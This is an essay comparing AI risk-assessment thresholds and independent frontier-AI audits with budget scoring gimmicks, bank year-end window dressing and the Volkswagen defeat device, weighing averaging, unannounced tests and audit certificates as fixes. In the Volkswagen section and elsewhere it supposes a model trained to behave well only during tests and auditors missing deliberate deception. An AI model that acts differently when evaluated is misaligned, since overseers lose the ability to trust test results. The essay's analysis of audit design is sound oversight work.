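AI rules count some effects that fall outside their cutoffs. The European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold, and the EU Code of Practice requires developers to update their reports after release. The California and New York laws give regulators no similar power over a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. So the premise that rules ignore such effects holds fairly well for US compute thresholds, and less well for the EU or for assessments tied to a release date.

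### Whether the assessor can use judgment

CBO has to score a tax cut as if it will expire on the date written in the legislation, and Sarin says scorekeepers have limited room to depart from the rules that members of Congress set. California's compute threshold is just as rigid, but the Commission can use some judgment when it designates models.

Company frameworks leave almost everything to the judgment of staff, who have to argue about how close a model is to a threshold. The premise is therefore false for these frameworks, but that is not very reassuring, because the staff work for the company being assessed. A developer with that much freedom has little need to design around the rules, since it can conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold or change the threshold. The closest budget parallel is the Senate's choice of a new baseline in 2025. The timing shifts of 2015 are a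 better parallel for a company trying to stay just under a compute threshold.

### Where budgets and AI models differ

A bill's text is public, so anyone could see in 2015 that Congress had moved the pension insurance premium. AI models are much harder to inspect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. They also explain how an accurate audit can mislead. Auditors might examine a well-behaved public product while staff use an internal version with broader permissions, or the company might loosen a filter after the auditors leave. The lack of a confirmed design-around by an AI developer is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it would be in budgeting.

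Budgets also measure everything in dollars. This makes gimmicks easy to measure but also tempting, because the $2.6 billion from the premium could pay for anything else in the deal. A developer that lowers its result on a bioweapons test can't use the reduction to offset extra cyberattack risk. If regulators combined the two in a single risk index, models would be easier to compare, but developers could offset a higher score on one risk with a lower score on the other.

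Congress has a better arrangement than many AI companies do, because CBO gains nothing when a bill passes, while many AI testers work for the company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a company certify its own product under commercial pressure.

A company cannot waive the AI Act the way Congress can waive its budget rules. The company can comply, lobby, leave the market or look for a way around the law, so a statute may push companies toward workarounds harder than budget rules push legislators. However, a company also risks a penalty if the regulator decides that its workaround was a violation, whereas senators are not fined for using sunsets.

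The most important difference is probably that budget mistakes are reversible. If a gimmick hides $100 billion of costs, a later Congress can raise taxes by $100 billion plus interest. Nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered disease, or recall a model's parameters after thieves have copied them. Regulators should therefore tolerate more false alarms than scorekeepers would, and some fixes that are too expensive for budget scoring may be worth the money for AI risk assessment.

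### Banks at the end of the year

Legislators differ from firms and spend other people's money, so it is useful to check the argument against evidence from companies that face fixed tests. Some of the best evidence comes from banks.

The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank regulation, scores large banks every year to list those whose failure would do the most damage. A bank's score is its average share of the group's business across 12 indicators, such as total size and derivatives contracts, measured in hundredths of a percent. A bank that scores 130 goes on the list and must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The requirement starts at 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets and rises to 1.5 percent at a score of 230.

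For 10 of the 12 indicators, which carry nearly 87 percent of the weight, only the value at the end of the bank's financial year counted. Suppose a bank has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 240 for most of the year. If it shrinks enough to score 225 on December 31, it needs €2.5 billion less capital, and it can grow back in January.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, looked for this pattern in quarterly data on 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020. Scores fell at year-end by about 5 points on average, but by nearly 20 points among the banks on the list, and by more than 70 at some of them. Without the year-end dip, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment in at least one year, three by joining the list and ten by moving up a step. Together they saved more than €31 billion of capital a year.

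Some of the shrinkage has other causes. Taxes and deposit insurance contributions can depend on year-end figures, and the European Central Bank (ECB, 2023) notes that demand for banks' services may also fall seasonally. Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions to window dressing.

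Seasonal effects are a harder way to explain the differences between banks. Garcia and colleagues found that banks on the list shrank more if capital requirements constrained them tightly. Some listed banks already faced a national requirement at least as high as the international one, so a lower score would not have reduced the capital they had to hold. Those banks behaved no differently from large banks outside the list. The banks with the most to gain therefore responded the most, and all four premises are roughly true of this test.

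The obvious fix is to use averages. If the bank in the example shrinks for ten of about 260 working days, its average score falls only from 240 to 239.4. To bring the average below 230 in ten days, it would have to cut its score by more than 260 points, which is impossible because its score is only 240. Garcia and colleagues cite Allen and Saunders (1992), who found that greater use of quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios at US banks.

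Regulators have been slow to apply that lesson here. The Basel Committee proposed averages in March 2024 and published its final measures against window dressing in October 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes daily averages for items that banks can trade quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for items that are costly to report or hard to manipulate. As of December 1, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

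### Volkswagen and the limit of design-around

Volkswagen went much further than the banks. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized official tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and cut emissions only during those tests.

Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to several cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

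Volkswagen committed fraud by hiding the software from regulators, which US law forbids, and by lying about it. The banks reported true figures for December 31, because they really were smaller that day. An AI developer would resemble the banks if it waited until just after a report's coverage date to give staff a new model. It would resemble Volkswagen if it trained a model to behave well only during tests and told a regulator that the results represented normal use.

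The two kinds of conduct need different remedies. Averaging works against a bank that shrinks its balance sheet for a week, but it would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software could have recognized a hundred official tests as easily as one. The researchers caught Volkswagen by testing the cars under conditions the company did not control.

### Outside auditors as scorekeepers

The closest AI counterpart to CBO would be an independent auditor with access to a company's private records. Brundage and colleagues propose such audits for developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check a company's claims and examine its models, computing hardware and decision-making. The proposal has four levels of assurance.

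| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Limited tests and company statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, staff interviews, repeats of company tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs |
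| 3 | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Audits at the lower levels can catch carelessness and some selective reporting, but the auditors largely assume that the company is honest, so they could easily miss an AI version of the Volkswagen software.

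The cost is modest for large companies. A level 1 audit would add around 3 to 5 percent to the roughly $11 million spent on computation for a model at the EU's threshold. For a model ten times larger, it would add about half a percent at most. Companies may worry more about the staff time and the risk of leaks than about the fee.

A few early versions of independent audits exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, and OpenAI has since begun its pilot with outside assessors on its premises. But California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. A bill's sponsors usually cannot decline a CBO estimate, but as long as AI audits are voluntary, careless companies can decline the audits that careful ones pay for.

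An auditor could also lose its independence. An AI company that chose and paid its auditor could replace it with a friendlier one if it disliked the findings. A senator who dislikes a CBO estimate can't do the same, because Congress funds CBO. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as failures of auditors who depended on a few large clients. In other fields, a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to its independence. An auditor that served only five frontier developers equally would exceed that level, with 20 percent of its fees coming from each.

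They propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that inspects the auditors themselves. They also want to find a way to pay auditors that does not depend on the companies being audited. One possibility would be a levy on all large developers, with a public body assigning the auditors. That would still leave a shortage of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies.

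Even a well-protected auditor may have little influence on the final decision. CBO's current-law estimate did not stop the 2025 tax bill. An auditor's report on a dangerous model could likewise be ignored unless someone were required to act on it.

### Rules against shifting and splitting

The 2010 ban on timing shifts and the new averages for banks both remove the benefit of a small move across a boundary. In AI, the closest equivalent is a rule that adds up related steps. The EU already does this when it counts all the computation a provider uses on one model. It could close a gap in its guidelines by also counting changes that unrelated companies make to a model, though a small company might then have to investigate a model's whole history before adjusting it.

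Averaging test results would be a mistake for dangerous abilities. A yearly average would still show that a bank is large if it shrinks for only one week, but an average result would hide the danger of a model that helps with a weapon on one day in thirty. Regulators could instead use the worst result from tests on dates that the developer cannot predict. That would deter a developer from tightening its filters only for an announced test, but the worst of many results will sometimes be due to chance, so testers would need to repeat that test before acting.

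The model an auditor tests can also differ from the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the two match. They also want companies to promise not to look at or train on an auditor's private questions without permission. Auditors can plant distinctive text among the questions to help detect later whether a company has trained a model on them.

Such rules will probably fail as the 2010 ban did, because its narrow definition missed most of the corporate tax shifts. If a law precisely defines splitting or shifting, developers can see which forms it still allows.

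### Estimates beyond the release date

The Senate asks CBO whether a bill will add to deficits in later decades. An AI regulator could similarly ask what a model might do a year after release, with better tools and more computation. Anthropic attempted this with its sixfold safety margin, but could not always demonstrate the margin in its tests.

A precise forecast may be too much to require, but as with long-term deficits, a forecast of direction could be enough. A developer might have to state whether it expects the model to cross a capability threshold within twelve months, give its reasons, and later report whether it was right. This would take little work for models far from a threshold. But a developer whose model was near one would have an obvious incentive to predict slow progress, and would face a penalty for being wrong only after the model was in use.

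Scoring temporary provisions as permanent also has an AI counterpart. A regulator could assess an "experimental" or "preview" version as if it were a general release, since many previews later become one. It could also ignore safeguards the developer has promised but not finished. No regulator seems to have adopted this as a general rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend a related test, in which auditors examine a model without its safeguards to see how bad things could get if those safeguards failed.

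This approach would overstate the risk of a real trial. Letting 200 trusted researchers try a model is a sensible way to find problems, and a developer might skip it if the full requirements applied. Regulators could exempt small trials, but they would have to limit size and duration, and some developers would run a series of trials just under both limits. Others might keep the model inside the company, and the public would learn even less about it.

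### Several horizons at once

A single test date is easy to plan around, and Congress has at times tested bills over several periods. Some AI regimes already similarly combine assessments at release with periodic reports. Brundage and colleagues would set the timing of each audit by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each new model or serious incident as it arose, and continuously monitor how systems in use behave.

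They also suggest certificates that name the model version, the safeguards and the way customers reach the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse until an auditor had reviewed the change. A developer could not, for example, rely on a good result from March after connecting the model to new tools in June.

Someone would have to decide what counts as a material change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on this for AI. If every adjustment triggered a review, a company that changed its filters daily would need hundreds of reviews a year, and auditors would probably start approving them without much thought. If only large changes triggered one, developers could avoid review by splitting an improvement into small updates, unless auditors compared each version with the last one they had fully reviewed.

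### Making safety rules harder to waive

Waiving a budget rule in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so the majority often needs help from senators who do not share its aims. Nothing similar protects an AI company's safety framework. Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing its policy, and the rules in California and the EU require companies to disclose changes but not to get them approved.

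A law could require an independent body to approve any change that weakens a safeguard, while letting companies strengthen their frameworks freely. Waiting for approval might do harm if an old threshold turned out to be useless, as Anthropic said some of its own had. A worse problem is that companies would anticipate the rule, and if promises were very hard to withdraw, careful lawyers would advise making weaker ones. An approval requirement would therefore work best alongside a legal minimum that companies could not negotiate.

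It could also fail in two other ways seen in budget history. Both parties have often voted to keep costs off the PAYGO scorecards, so a high voting threshold does not help when everyone wants the exception. And in 2025 the Senate majority changed the baseline instead of seeking a waiver. A company could similarly claim that it was clarifying a safeguard rather than weakening it, so the independent body would need the power to decide which it was.

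### Fixed lines or judgment?

All of these fixes leave a choice between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what is allowed, like a speed limit of 50, while a standard leaves the decision to an official or a court, like a duty to drive with reasonable care. Design-arounds mostly exploit rules, which is one argument for replacing thresholds with a general duty to keep risks acceptable.

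Fixed lines have advantages, though. A start-up can estimate its training compute in advance, and an inspector can check the figure without expertise in biology. Companies also have a hard time getting special treatment, because the official applying the rule has no discretion. They can lobby over where the line goes, as they did in Brussels and Sacramento, but once it is set, it applies to their competitors too.

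Standards cost more and are less certain. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care with frontier AI, so a court could find a business negligent years after it deployed a system in good faith. Officials would also need the expertise to disagree with a developer about its own model. They might use their discretion to help their own side, as the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee did in 2025.

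Regulators can reduce the incentive to game a fixed line by replacing one large step with many small ones. The Federal Reserve also proposes to reduce the "cliff effects" of large steps. Suppose the bank with €500 billion of assets scores 230. If its capital requirement changes in steps of half a percentage point, it saves €2.5 billion of capital by lowering its score one point. If the requirement instead rose by 0.05 percentage points for every ten points of score, the same one-point drop would save €250 million. But a bank that reduced its score by 70 points would still save €1.75 billion, so smaller steps work best together with averages.

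A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed threshold to decide which developers are examined, and to let auditors use judgment in reaching their findings. Auditors would still need some fixed criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and their standard for success before seeing any results, which makes it harder for a company to talk them out of an unfavorable finding.

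It also matters whether regulators can use their discretion to add companies below a threshold or to exempt companies above it. Bank supervisors can in exceptional cases add a bank whose score is below 130 to the list, and the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. When regulators can only add companies, one just under the threshold cannot be sure of avoiding the rules, and one above it gains nothing by lobbying for an exemption. But small developers lose some of the certainty that a threshold was supposed to give them. The power also deters companies from designing around the threshold only if they believe the regulator will use it, and a regulator with few experts may prefer to rely on the number.
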